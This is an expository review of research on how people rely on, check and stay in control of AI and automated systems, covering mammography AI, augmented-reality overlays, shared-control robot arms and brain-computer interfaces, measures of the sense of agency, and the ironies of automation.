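The left side is the wrong advice she corrects, and the right side is the correct advice she rejects. Suppose she catches half of the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she does better than the AI alone as long as she rejects less than about 17% of its correct advice. If it is right 95% of the time, the limit is 2.6%. A doctor who overrides a highly accurate system whenever she has a slight doubt will probably make its results worse.

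*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which AI support improved cancer detection. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read the images without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, although the difference was not statistically significant. In interim results, AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

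This doesn't contradict Dratsch's experiment. The Swedish radiologists may also have made some mistakes by accepting the AI's errors, but any such losses were smaller than the gains. The trial compared two ways of running a screening programme and did not test how readers responded to planted errors. Its result is more useful to a woman deciding whether to attend screening, but an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the AI got worse without anyone noticing would learn more from Dratsch's experiment.

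The algebra also treats all mistakes as equally bad. A doctor may be right to order another scan after an AI's all-clear, even if the all-clear is usually correct, because an unnecessary scan does much less harm than a missed cancer. Average accuracy also leaves out what the person knows about a particular case. The glasses may be far better than their wearer at comparing prices in 50 shops, so she has little reason to repeat the search. But she knows which lamp she pointed at, so she should overrule them about that, however good their record is.

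## What happens when AI advice is drawn into the user's view of the world

The wearer has to compare her glasses' choice with what she sees before she can overrule them about the lamp. Augmented reality, which overlays computer images on a person's surroundings, seems well suited to this. A green outline around the floor lamp lets her see at once that the glasses picked the wrong one, whereas the words "floor lamp" would leave her to work out which object they refer to. Displays like this may soon be common. Gao and colleagues cite a forecast that annual shipments of see-through glasses with overlays will roughly quadruple between 2026 and 2030.

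In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?*, Liu, Suma Rosenberg and colleagues (2026) at the University of Minnesota found that people were worse at judging an AI's advice when they saw it in place. The researchers had expected this view to help, because people wouldn't have to translate a map into the building around them.

### Choosing a coffee machine in 20 seconds

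Thirty-two people wearing an Apple Vision Pro stood in a real two-floor building and had 20 seconds to say which of four virtual coffee machines would get them a coffee soonest. The answer depended on the walking distance $d$ in metres and the number of people in the queue, $n$:

$$T = \frac{d}{1\text{ m/s}} + 15\text{ s} \times n$$

A machine 60 metres away on foot with one person waiting takes 75 seconds, so it is faster than one 30 metres away on foot with four people waiting, which takes 90. The straight-line distance to all four machines was the same, so participants had to work out the walking routes.

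In the "X-ray" view, the headset drew the inside of the building at full size over the real walls. Participants could see the machines through walls and floors, with human figures queuing at them. In the other view, the same headset showed a flat map with symbols. With each view, each participant made eight choices alone and eight more while a simulated AI highlighted one machine. The AI suggested the best machine five times out of eight, a middling one twice and the worst once. With one point for the best machine and half a point for a middling one, it averaged 0.75. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not how often, and they never learned whether their own choices were right.

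| | X-ray view | Flat map |
|---|---|---|
| Median score without AI | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| Median score with AI | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Wrong suggestions followed, per eight trials | 1.41 | 0.72 |
| Suggestions rejected for a worse machine, per eight trials | 1.63 | 0.84 |
| Average time to answer with AI | 13.0 s | 12.1 s |
| Median error rate when pointing to the chosen machine | 0% | 8% |

Three of the eight suggestions did not point to the best machine, so participants followed roughly 47% of the wrong advice in the X-ray view and 24% with the map. These percentages are approximate because the team dropped the 55 of 1,024 trials in which people ran out of time, most of them in the X-ray view.

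Participants did worse in the X-ray view but were about as confident as in the other conditions. The X-ray view did help them know where things were. When they pointed to the machine they had picked after each choice, they made fewer mistakes than with the map. Someone who has to run to an exit needs to know where it is as well as which one to choose.

### Too hard to check, or too easy to trust?

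Liu and colleagues concluded that the X-ray view caused mainly overreliance. They compared participants with someone picking machines at random, who would on average follow 0.75 wrong suggestions in eight trials and reject 4.25 suggestions in favor of a worse machine. Participants using the X-ray view followed more wrong suggestions than that and rejected far fewer in favor of a worse one. But anyone who gives the advice some weight will agree with it more often than a random chooser, whether it is right or wrong, so this comparison can't explain why the X-ray view did worse than the map.

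Both kinds of error were roughly twice as common in the X-ray view as with the map. With the map, participants followed about 83% of the right advice and 24% of the wrong advice, a gap of 59 percentage points. In the X-ray view, they followed about 67% and 47%, a gap of 20 points. They were therefore worse at telling right advice from wrong in the X-ray view. If they had simply trusted the AI more, they would have followed more of both. The figures for right advice are slightly too low, because the team also counted it as a rejection when someone swapped a middling suggestion for the worst machine.

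The X-ray view itself may be the reason, since participants did much worse in it even without AI advice. In interviews, some said that the figures in a queue hid one another, so they couldn't count them. A machine seen through a wall also looked close even when the route to it was long. "I think this way is shorter but it's actually longer," one participant said.

The AI influenced people more in the X-ray view than with the map. In the X-ray view, right advice raised their median score by 0.20 compared with no advice, and wrong advice lowered it by 0.16. With the map, neither made a significant difference. Of the 32 participants, 22 said that with the map they made their own choice before looking at the AI's, while in the X-ray view they often started from its suggestion.

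This could reflect greater trust, but it is also sensible for people who can't see the answer themselves. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 0.75, better than the 0.70 participants typically managed in the X-ray view but worse than the 0.88 they managed with the map. So in the X-ray view they followed too much wrong advice, yet would have scored higher by following the AI every time. On the cost-benefit account of checking, the X-ray view made checking harder and less likely to reveal a mistake.

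Liu and colleagues accept part of this explanation, writing that the overreliance seems to come from the difficulty of judging the scene rather than from blind trust. But they also suggest that the realistic view made people trust the advice more and think less, and several participants did say that the realism increased their trust. Their other evidence is that people with AI advice decided faster in the X-ray view. They took 11.2 seconds, compared with 12.1 with the map, after the team subtracted the time spent finding the first two machines in the X-ray view. Without AI, the times did not differ significantly. The advice does seem to have shortened deliberation in the X-ray view, but people might deliberate less because they trust the AI or because they have given up on counting the queue.

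The experiment also tested only one way an interface can become seamless, which is putting advice into the scene. It didn't test an invisible interface, because the X-ray view filled the building with cubes and human figures, and both views appeared in the same headset.

A follow-up experiment could separate the two explanations by making the views equally easy to check. The team could print each machine's walking time and queue length beside it in both views, and adjust the display until people scored the same in each without AI. If people still followed more wrong advice in the X-ray view, the likely cause would be placing the advice in the scene. The team could also make the map harder to read, blurring it until unaided scores fell to 0.66. If difficulty is the cause, people using the blurred map should also follow about half of the wrong advice.

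Neither change would isolate the effect of the AI's highlight. A study could do that by giving all participants the distances and queues on the same map, then showing the highlight to half of them on the map and to the other half in their view of the building. Participants should also make a choice before they see the advice, as they do in most studies of reliance.

### An arrow, a map and a picture

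An earlier experiment also suggests that the opportunity to check matters more than where the advice appears. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 students looked for one object among 48 similar ones built from toy bricks and spread around a room. Each student studied a picture of the target for five seconds, then searched while wearing Microsoft's HoloLens 2 headset. Without help, they were right about 65% of the time.

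The headset gave three kinds of help. One was an arrow that kept pointing at the target as the wearer's head turned, and another was a small map, fixed in place on the display, with the target highlighted. The third was a picture of the target, which stayed in view but didn't show where to look. For half of the students, the target was missing in 17% of the trials. In those trials, the arrow or map marked a lookalike, and the right response was to report that the target wasn't there.

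Students answered correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the picture, the figures were 80% and 43%. The map misled people almost exactly as often as the arrow, even though it wasn't anchored to anything in the room. This suggests that placing advice in the world wasn't the main problem.

The picture probably helped because students could compare it with the object in front of them, whereas with the arrow or the map they had to remember what the target looked like. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the picture always showed the true target and so never directed anyone to the lookalike. Students also took longer with the picture than with no help at all. Each student saw only two wrong cues of each kind.

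Despite the harm from wrong arrows, the arrow was worth having. If it is right a share $p$ of the time, and people behave as they did here, it improves on unaided search when

$$89p + 13(1-p) > 65$$

which holds when $p$ is above about 0.68. At the 83% used in the experiment, the arrow gives about 76% correct answers. That may not be good enough for a soldier, who makes a much worse mistake by shooting at the wrong target than by overlooking one.

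Warden and colleagues describe a similar experiment with soldiers, in which a cue that was right 85% of the time appeared either on a handheld display or as an arrow in a headset. The headset arrow helped more when it was right and did more harm when it marked something that wasn't a target. This is better evidence that placing advice in the scene can itself increase overreliance. Still, soldiers using the handheld display may examine the marked place more carefully just because looking down and then finding it in the terrain takes longer.

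The idea that realism creates trust has less support. In *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, Yeh (2000) found that the realism of the images did not directly influence trust in the display. Today's headsets produce far more convincing images, so the effect is worth testing again.

### What people miss behind the overlay

Following a wrong arrow is an error of commission. An overlay can also cause errors of omission by holding the wearer's attention so that they miss something else in plain sight. Researchers call this attentional tunneling. In the experiment with soldiers, those who used the headset cue were more likely to miss other, more urgent threats that the system hadn't marked. Yeh likewise found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. People noticed more of the unexpected targets when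 the cues were sometimes wrong, perhaps because they kept looking around.

The effect isn't always clear. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments in which people followed wrong cues but showed only a trend towards missing an urgent target that had no cue.

Pilots have used overlays for much longer. Their head-up displays project flight information onto a transparent screen in front of them. Fadden, Wickens and Ververs (2000), in *Costs and Benefits of Head up Displays*, pooled all the studies they could find that compared these displays with the same information shown lower in the cockpit. Head-up displays were better for most tasks, especially when the symbols lined up with the world outside. During the final approach, pilots using them were worse at detecting events, but only completely unexpected ones. An overlay might therefore pass years of routine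 tests and still cause a pilot to miss an aircraft on the runway.

Surgeons face a similar problem when guidance appears over the view from a camera inside the body. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments on this, none of which used headsets or AI. In one, surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model of a patient's head that contained a stray screw and a misplaced optic nerve. Those who saw outlines of the anatomy drawn over the picture steered more accurately, but only one of 15 noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 who saw the ordinary picture.

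The other experiments make it less certain that the overlay was to blame. In one, nine of ten people without guidance noticed a surgical clip, compared with four of ten who had guidance on a separate screen and two to four of ten in the groups with overlays. Looking at guidance of any kind may therefore take attention away from the patient. In another, surgeons watched a video of an operation, and the overlay made no substantial difference to whether they noticed a forgotten swab. But only 8% of those who also had to count the movements of the instruments noticed it, compared with 47% of the rest. The groups were small, and Hults and colleagues point out that in several of the experiments it was unclear how the researchers decided that someone had noticed.

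Part of the problem is visual clutter. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *Clutter costs in head-mounted displays*, showed 49 students a map either laid over a landscape or beside it. The students took slightly longer with the overlay, 7.90 seconds instead of 7.45. They also made more mistakes when searching the landscape for camouflaged soldiers and vehicles, but fewer when reading the map. The overall error rate was about the same, so the total alone would not have shown this shift.

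*You Cannot Optimize What You Cannot Measure* (Janaka, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a general weakness of research on see-through headsets. Many studies measure only the digital task, and very few last longer than one session. The paper's example is GlassMessaging, a system for sending messages through glasses. It made messaging 40% faster, but accuracy on the physical task people were doing at the same time fell from 99.1% to 96.6%. The error rate on that task nearly quadrupled, from 0.9% to 3.4%, so someone chopping vegetables might be better off with slower messaging.

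### Where overlays help

Leaving the guidance on a separate screen has drawbacks too. A surgeon placing spinal screws with ordinary navigation equipment has to look away from the patient to a monitor, and an instrument can slip in the meantime. *Augmented reality for minimally invasive spinal surgery* presents this as a main argument for overlays. It cites a simulation in which distracted surgeons took 30 to 40% longer, although being distracted isn't quite the same as glancing at a monitor that shows where the screw should go.

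The benefits are clearest when people have to follow a known procedure. *Guided Reality* (2025) cites earlier studies in which augmented-reality instructions reduced task time, errors and mental effort. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), hospital staff assembled surgical instruments during a simulated operation, using either a paper manual or animated instructions overlaid on their view. They rated mental demand at 43 out of 100 and time pressure at 33 with the overlay, compared with 76 and 73 with paper. Because the alternative was paper, some of the benefit may have come from the animations, which a tablet could also show.

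The overlay helped staff who had used the instruments fewer than four times before, but its advantage disappeared between four and six uses. Beginners have the most to gain from instructions placed in their view, but they are also the least likely to know when an instruction is wrong. An AI system can at least show them its record of the task so that they can compare it with their own work. *RegulAR* (2026) describes a headset assistant for kitchen tasks that uses a multimodal model to follow the wearer's progress. It displays the steps it has marked as completed along with the next one, so if it lists the salt as added when the wearer hasn't added any, she can tell that its record is wrong.

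Evidence from real operating rooms is more limited. *Utility of optical see-through head mounted displays in augmented reality-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons had used comparatively few of these headset systems on patients, and that researchers had rarely shown them to be useful. The review suggests placing guidance beside the surgical view instead of over it. The surgeon could then consult the guidance without it blocking her view of the patient, though the experiment with the surgical clip suggests that she might still miss something while looking at it.

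## Shared control and the feeling of being in control

In shared control, the system blends the machine's commands with the surgeon's, often many times a second. She can't ignore the machine's input as she could ignore guidance displayed beside her view, because she never receives it as separate advice to accept or reject.

### Blending two commands

The simplest way to combine the commands is a weighted average:

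$$\text{action} = (1-a)\times\text{human command} + a\times\text{machine command}$$

When $a$ is 0, the person does everything, and when it is 1, the machine does. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) used this formula for a robot arm that people steer with a joystick. It works the same way for a cursor.

Suppose a person pushes the cursor right at full speed while the machine predicts that she wants a target straight up. With each command written as (right, up) and $a$ = 0.7, the result is

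$$0.3\times(1,\,0) + 0.7\times(0,\,1) = (0.3,\ 0.7)$$

The cursor sets off about 67 degrees from the direction she pushed and only 23 degrees from the machine's. It moves at 76% of full speed because the two commands point in different directions.

Pushing another way doesn't help much. If she pushes straight down, the result is (0, 0.4) and the cursor keeps climbing. When $a$ is above 0.5, the furthest she can bend the path away from the machine's direction is

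$$\theta_{\max} = \arcsin\frac{1-a}{a}$$

For $a$ = 0.7, that is about 25 degrees. At 0.5 she is just able to hold the cursor still, and below 0.5 she can move it anywhere. A seemingly small increase in $a$, from 0.4 to 0.6, leaves her unable to turn back while the machine aims at the same target.

How much control the user keeps also depends on what the formula applies to. In Collier and colleagues' system, it sets only the arm's direction, and the joystick sets the speed. At $a$ = 1, pushing the joystick in any direction moves the arm towards the object, so the user can stop the arm by letting go but cannot steer it.

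### How the machine predicts the goal

To aim at anything, the machine has to estimate where the person is heading. One method compares her recent commands with the ones she would probably give for each possible target. Say there are two targets, one straight up and one to the right, and readings of her intended direction are typically off by 40 degrees. The first reading points 60 degrees above the horizontal, which is 30 degrees from the upper target and 60 from the other. If the errors follow a bell curve, this reading favours the upper target by a factor of

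$$e^{(60^2-30^2)/(2\times 40^2)} \approx 2.3$$

If both targets were equally likely beforehand, the upper one now has a 70% probability. After three such readings with independent errors, its probability is about 93%, or odds of about 13 to 1.

Collier and colleagues explain that in many systems $a$ rises with the machine's confidence in the goal. With two targets, a designer might set $a = 2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of the likelier target, and cap it at 0.7. Then $a$ is 0 when both targets are equally likely, 0.4 after the first reading and 0.7 after the third.

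Now the person pushes exactly right. That one reading favours the right-hand target by about 13 to 1, which cancels the other three readings. The share $a$ falls to 0, and she is steering by herself again. The 67-degree error is therefore brief here, provided that the right-hand target is on the system's list. If the list comes from a camera and that target is out of view, pushing right won't make the system rate it as more likely. A system that averages over many readings to smooth out noise will also respond more slowly when she changes her mind.

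### A brain-computer interface with an AI copilot

Predicting the goal helps most when the person's own signal is poor. In 2025, Jonathan Kao's group at UCLA described a brain-computer interface with an AI "copilot" in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), participants wore a cap that records electrical brain activity from the scalp (EEG). The cap requires no surgery, but wearable systems have been less reliable than implants at detecting brain signals.

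*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a review, describes a decoder in which a neural network extracts features from the EEG and a Kalman filter turns them into a movement. The filter combines each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones. The system keeps adjusting the decoder while the person uses it. A separate AI system with a camera observes the decoded movements, infers what the person is trying to do and helps guide the cursor or robotic arm.

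Four people tested the system, three without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. With the copilot, the participants without impairments reached targets 2.1 times as fast, and the paralysed man 3.9 times as fast. In the other task, they used the arm to move four blocks to set positions on a table. The paralysed man couldn't complete this task without the copilot, but with it he had a success rate of 93% and took about six and a half minutes.

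These gains are large, but they were measured in very few people. People paralysed from the waist down can usually still use their hands, so the test also didn't show how well the system works for people who can't move their arms, who have the most to gain.

### Who produced the success?

The copilot was clearly necessary for the block task, but the success rate doesn't show how much the man contributed. A robot arm with a camera and a list of where each block belongs could move four blocks without a person. The cursor task would be harder for the copilot alone if it weren't given the next target, since a random choice among the eight targets would be right only one time in eight.

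When the person and the machine are aiming at the same thing, success doesn't show how much each contributed. One test would be to feed the copilot brain signals from someone who is resting and see how much of the task it still completes. Another would be to let the participant secretly choose a different block and see whether the arm goes to it. Both tests assume that a person controls an outcome to the extent that she would have got a different one if she had wanted it.

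By that standard, a machine can do most of a task and leave the person in control. WBHM's *Amputees often feel disconnected from their bionic hands* reports a University of Utah experiment in which four people without a natural hand used a bionic one to pick up a cup and pretend to drink from it. They did this very reliably with AI assistance, but crushed or dropped the cup every time without it. The AI uses sensors to gauge the object's distance and shape, and each finger then moves into contact automatically. The Utah NeuroRobotics Lab (2026) says users "maintain control" while this happens, which seems fair if they decide whether to pick up the cup and when to put it down. They give up control of how hard each finger presses, but people with natural hands rarely think about that either.

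The users also found the tasks less mentally demanding, although Nature Asia (2025) notes that researchers still need to study long-term use. According to the University of Utah's *U engineers give a bionic hand a mind of its own*, the team next wants the hand to "blend seamlessly with thought-based control". If that succeeds, a wearer who drops a cup may find it hard to tell whether her command or the hand's adjustment caused the drop.

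Some systems leave the person even less to do. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* (2018), seven able-bodied people used brain signals or eye movements only to start each step of taking a drink, such as reaching for the cup or grasping it. Starting a step took 2.12 seconds on average. A camera-guided exoskeleton then determined the path and moved the arm.

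People don't always want this much help. *Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs) for daily activities* (2026) describes work by Douglas and colleagues in which more autonomy reduced users' workload without changing accuracy or efficiency. But *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* (2020) cites evidence that users preferred more control even though highly autonomous systems can outperform them. Collier and colleagues describe a three-week study in which people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm either manually or with full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but manual users were more satisfied on average at the end. In another study they cite, people could adjust how the system blended the commands, and they chose settings that performed worse even after trying the best one.

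### Steering wheels and joysticks that push back

With a blended cursor, the person sees the result but can't feel the machine's command. Haptic shared control applies that command as a force on the control the person is holding. In a car with this kind of lane assistance, a motor turns the steering wheel while the driver holds it. If the motor pulls left with a torque of 2 newton-metres and she pulls right with 3, a net torque of 1 newton-metre turns the wheel right, and she feels the motor resisting.

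A joystick can do the same by growing stiffer in directions the machine is set to discourage. In both cases, the person feels a disagreement as it happens, in the hand that can correct it. Whether she can overrule the machine depends on the motor's strength relative to her arm's, much as it depends on $a$ with the cursor. She learns less from the feedback when she relaxes her grip, because a smoothly turning wheel then feels much the same whether or not the motor is steering correctly.

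There is some evidence that shared control helps outside cars. In *Haptic shared control improves neural efficiency during myoelectric prosthesis use*, Thomas, Miller and colleagues (2023) found that haptic shared control improved neural efficiency in people using a prosthesis that reads muscle signals. Neural efficiency is roughly how well someone performs for the mental effort they put in.

### Measuring the sense of agency

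The easiest way to find out whether people feel in control is to ask them. Evangelou, Georgiou and colleagues (2025), in *Sense of agency in gesture-based interactions*, had people rate statements such as "I feel in control when making my gesture command" from 1 to 7. But people give these ratings afterwards, when they can reason about what must have happened.

Psychologists therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding, which Haggard and colleagues reported in 2002. When people do something on purpose and it has a clear effect, the action and the effect seem closer together in time than they were. Someone who hears a tone 400 milliseconds after pressing a key might estimate the gap at 350. When the movement is involuntary, the gap seems longer than it was.

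*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes two main ways to measure this. In the Libet clock method, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they acted or when the effect came. This shows whether the action seemed later or the effect seemed earlier, but it takes a long time and doesn't work well alongside a complicated visual task. In the other method, people estimate the interval between the action and the effect in milliseconds, which is quicker but shows only the combined shift.

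Many researchers interpret binding as a sign of the *feeling* of agency, the background sense of "I did that" that people have before they think about it. Questionnaires measure the *judgement* of agency, a conclusion people reach afterwards. This distinction could explain why the two measures sometimes disagree.

Another possible explanation for binding is that people expect a cause and its effect to be close together in time, whoever or whatever the cause was. A voluntary key press would then produce binding because it is an obvious cause, and the time estimates would be a poor measure of feeling in control.

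One result from an experiment by Obhi and Hall, which Didion and colleagues summarize, fits either account. Two people each pressed a button, one acting first and the other responding, and a tone followed. Only the first person judged that she had caused the tone, but both showed binding. Obhi and Hall concluded that the pair had formed a shared "we" identity. Someone who thinks binding reflects causality could reply that both people had witnessed the same cause and effect. A second result is harder to explain by causality alone. When a computer replaced one of the partners, the binding disappeared, though people still judged that they had caused the tone when the researchers told them they had.

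Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, cite recent work questioning whether implicit measures such as binding predict anything that matters to users. Until researchers settle this, a 40-millisecond difference in a time estimate is weak evidence that one interface gives people more control than another.

### More help, less sense of agency

David Coyle and colleagues brought intentional binding into the study of how people use computers in 2012. In one experiment, they varied how much a computer helped people with a task. People kept a sense of agency when the computer helped a little, but that sense fell when it helped a lot, even when the help got them to their goal. In the same year, Berberian and colleagues reported similar results with automated air traffic control.

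Collier and colleagues found the same trade-off with a robot arm. Their 24 participants used a joystick to guide a gripper to a small can of tomato paste while the researchers varied $a$ between 0 and 1 without telling them its value. Higher values improved performance but lowered participants' ratings of their own agency.

The improvement in performance is less surprising given that the team measured it by the length of the gripper's path. The machine's command always pointed straight at the object, so giving it more weight would almost inevitably shorten the path. The drop in agency is more informative, because people felt less in control even though the system already had the right goal and was moving the arm toward it.

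Collier and colleagues explain this with the comparator model, in which people compare what they expected their action to do with what happened, and feel less agency when the two differ. They suggest tracking the angle between the user's command and the movement the system carries out, which is 67 degrees in the cursor example. A questionnaire can only be given after the person has finished, but a system can calculate this angle continuously and could reduce its own share of control when the angle stays large.

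The angle captures only part of the sense of agency, and Collier and colleagues don't propose it as a full measure. If the person happens to push in the direction the machine is aiming, the angle is zero whether the machine's share of control is 10% or 100%. At 100%, she could no longer steer, but she would see nothing wrong and wouldn't find out.

Agency may depend as much on who gives a machine its instructions as on how much it does by itself. Yang and colleagues asked 21 people, most of them young women, to imagine using four household robots. The robots were fully autonomous, programmed by the user's own demonstrations, driven remotely by a professional or driven by the user. Each person rated her sense of agency on a five-point scale. In the team's statistical model, the scores relative to the robot that the user drove were

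- 0.87 points lower for the robot she had programmed
- 1.88 points lower for the fully autonomous robot
- 2.00 points lower for the robot that a professional drove

A robot that acted by itself on the user's instructions reduced her agency less than half as much as one that a stranger steered. Part of this result may come from how the team described the robots. They mentioned that the user could take over the programmed robot with a controller, while the autonomous robot could only be switched off. Nobody in the study had used any of the robots. In riskier situations, such as preparing a snack for a child with allergies, people gave more weight to keeping control.

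### Gestures, and muscles that move first

According to Evangelou and colleagues, a 2017 experiment by Martinez and colleagues found about as much binding with a gesture in the air as with a physical button, even though the gesture meets no resistance. Binding was stronger when people felt ultrasound on the hand or heard a sound than when they saw the result.

Evangelou and colleagues tested this with a mock car menu. Participants held up four fingers to select the fan or three to select the seat heating. After 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds, they either felt a pattern of ultrasound on the hand or saw an animation, and then estimated the delay. Among the 35 people analysed, touch again produced more binding than sight. It made no difference whether the pattern meant something, such as a circling motion for the fan. People with a stronger sense of agency also tended to trust the system more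 and find it more usable.

Two of the four researchers work for Ultraleap, whose ultrasound device they tested. A more basic problem is that people may judge delays differently when they end in a touch rather than a picture, regardless of who caused the touch. To test this, the experiment would need a condition in which the same touches and pictures followed an event that the participant hadn't caused. A 2015 study by Limerick and colleagues found less binding with voice commands than with a keyboard. If that reflects a real loss of agency, it directly affects voice-controlled glasses.

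Electrical muscle stimulation goes further than any gesture system because it can move a person's finger before she moves it herself. Electrodes on the skin deliver a current that makes the muscle contract, whereas the sEMG wristband only reads the muscle's own signals. Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), whom Didion and colleagues cite, worked on speeding up people's reactions in this way "without compromising agency".

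The comparator model suggests how a person could feel in control of a movement caused by electrical stimulation. If the current moves the finger she was about to move, slightly before she would have moved it, the result matches her intention and she has little reason to notice the help. A current that came much too early or moved the wrong finger would feel like an outside force. But well-timed stimulation also removes the last fraction of a second in which she might have held back, so she could feel that she made the movement and wrongly believe she could have stopped it.

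### Telling a computer to act

A person pushing a cursor moves continuously, whereas someone who asks an AI agent to buy a lamp gives one instruction and the agent does the rest. Didion and colleagues studied this kind of delegation in two online experiments.

The first experiment adapted one by Pfister and colleagues in which one person's button press prompted another person to act. In the original, the "leader" showed binding for the follower's action, but neither person showed it for the final outcome. Didion and colleagues replaced the follower with a computer. Participants pressed a key and heard a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right" and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the rounds, they pressed an arrow key and the computer announced that direction. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose a direction at random.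 After each round, they estimated one of the three intervals between these events.

Didion and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this design. The beep separated the person's command from the computer's response, and participants had no reason to care where the square went. The second experiment therefore dropped the beep and turned the task into a game. A ghost moved left or right, and participants won or lost 10 points depending on the direction. They also rated how much they had caused the ghost's movement, from 0 ("I did not cause the movement") to 4 ("It was me who caused the movement").

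| Interval that people estimated | First experiment (35 people analysed) | Second experiment (47 people analysed) |
|---|---|---|
| Key press to beep | Seemed shorter: binding | No beep |
| Beep or key press to the computer's voice | No clear error | Seemed shorter by 42 ms: binding |
| Computer's voice to movement on the screen | Seemed longer | Seemed longer by 31 ms, not statistically significant |

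Binding for the computer's action appeared only in the second experiment, when that action directly followed the key press. Neither experiment showed binding for the final outcome, and choosing the direction did not affect binding in either experiment.

Participants mostly said that they had caused the ghost's movement when they had picked the direction. When they had pressed the space bar, they mostly said that they hadn't caused it, whether they won or lost points. The ghost wouldn't have moved if they hadn't pressed the key, so they seem to have taken "causing the movement" to mean deciding where the ghost went.

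Didion and colleagues conclude that people judge that they caused an outcome when their command is specific and the outcome is meaningful. The evidence for the first condition is good, but the second is less certain because they asked for judgements only in the game and never compared it with a version in which the outcome didn't matter.

The binding results need more caution. People tend to underestimate longer intervals relative to shorter ones, so the team used a regression to remove the effect of length and analysed the remaining errors. Those errors average about zero across all the trials, so if one of two intervals is below zero, the other will be above it. The 42 milliseconds therefore show that the first interval seemed short compared with the second, but not that people underestimated it. However, Didion and colleagues report a similar pattern in the uncorrected errors from the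 first experiment.

The intervals also differed in more than who was acting. One ran from a key press to a voice, and the other from a voice to a moving picture. A spoken word takes time, so people may have been unsure when to start counting. To rule this out, the experiment would need rounds in which the computer spoke and the ghost moved without any key press.

Didion and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to reflect on their instructions, because designers can't rely on people instinctively feeling responsible for what a computer does next. They suggest that some friction could help. They also accept that moving a ghost is very different from supervising a military system or instructing a personal agent. Still, the difference in judgements suggests that a woman who said "the black desk lamp, under $60" would probably feel more responsible for the order than one who said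 "buy me one of those" and let the glasses choose.

### Feeling in control and having control

In the game, people who chose the direction had full control over it, and people who pressed the space bar had none. Binding was the same in both cases. People's judgements of how much control they had closely followed the real difference, but the game made it obvious who had chosen.

People can misjudge their control when the situation is less clear. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which a participant wore a smock and kept her arms at her sides. An experimenter behind her reached forward through the sleeves, so that the experimenter's arms appeared to be hers. Participants had no control over those arms but reported some, particularly when they heard instructions for each movement in advance. Gamblers make a similar mistake when they bet more because they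 started the bet themselves, which does not change the odds.

An assistant that announces each step before taking it could have the same effect as the instructions in Wegner's experiment. Hearing "Ordering the floor lamp now" might make the wearer feel involved in the decision, even if the order has already gone through. She has actual control only if she can still stop the order by saying "stop".

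People can also feel less in control than they are. Users of Collier and colleagues' arm could stop it at any moment by releasing the joystick, and it was heading for the object they wanted, but they felt less in control as the machine's share of control rose. A designer who relied on their ratings might reduce the assistance, making the task harder for a disabled user without giving them more control over the result.

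Maes wanted users never to feel out of control. Questionnaires can test whether an interface achieves that, but not whether the user could have changed what happened. Since people with a stronger sense of agency also tended to trust Evangelou and colleagues' system more, an interface that raised the feeling of control without giving users more control might make them check the system less. To measure control itself, a researcher can give people a goal the machine doesn't expect, or ask them to change goals halfway through, and record how often they succeed and how long it takes. A cursor user could be asked to turn right while the machine is aiming up. The researcher could also ask someone wearing the glasses to switch to a different lamp after the agent has started the order, and record which lamp arrives.

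## Supervising an automated system and taking over from it

Someone who has watched a machine work correctly for months may have to take over with much less information than a wearer who changes an order she has just given. Researchers call a supervisor "out of the loop" when she no longer knows enough about the system to step in well. Most of the evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars, but people who supervise AI agents are running into many of the same difficulties.

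### The ironies of automation

The classic explanation is a five-page paper on industrial control, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983). An irony in this sense is a solution that makes the problem bigger, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) put it in *The ironies of 'human factors'*. Bainbridge's argument runs as follows:

1. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate every task they can. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.
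2. The operator also has to watch the automation and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill fades without use, so after months of watching, a former expert may handle the plant like a novice. She also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy correction.
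4. Taking over requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain and keep by using it. The first automated plants had supervisors who had once run them by hand, but later generations would never have that experience.
5. It also requires an up-to-date picture of the process. Operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one, and someone who has to act within a minute can't.
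6. By the time she takes over, something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual and probably has less.

Good automation can also hide a fault. If a tank has a small leak, an automatic valve lets in more water and the level looks normal until the leak grows beyond what the valve can make up for. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

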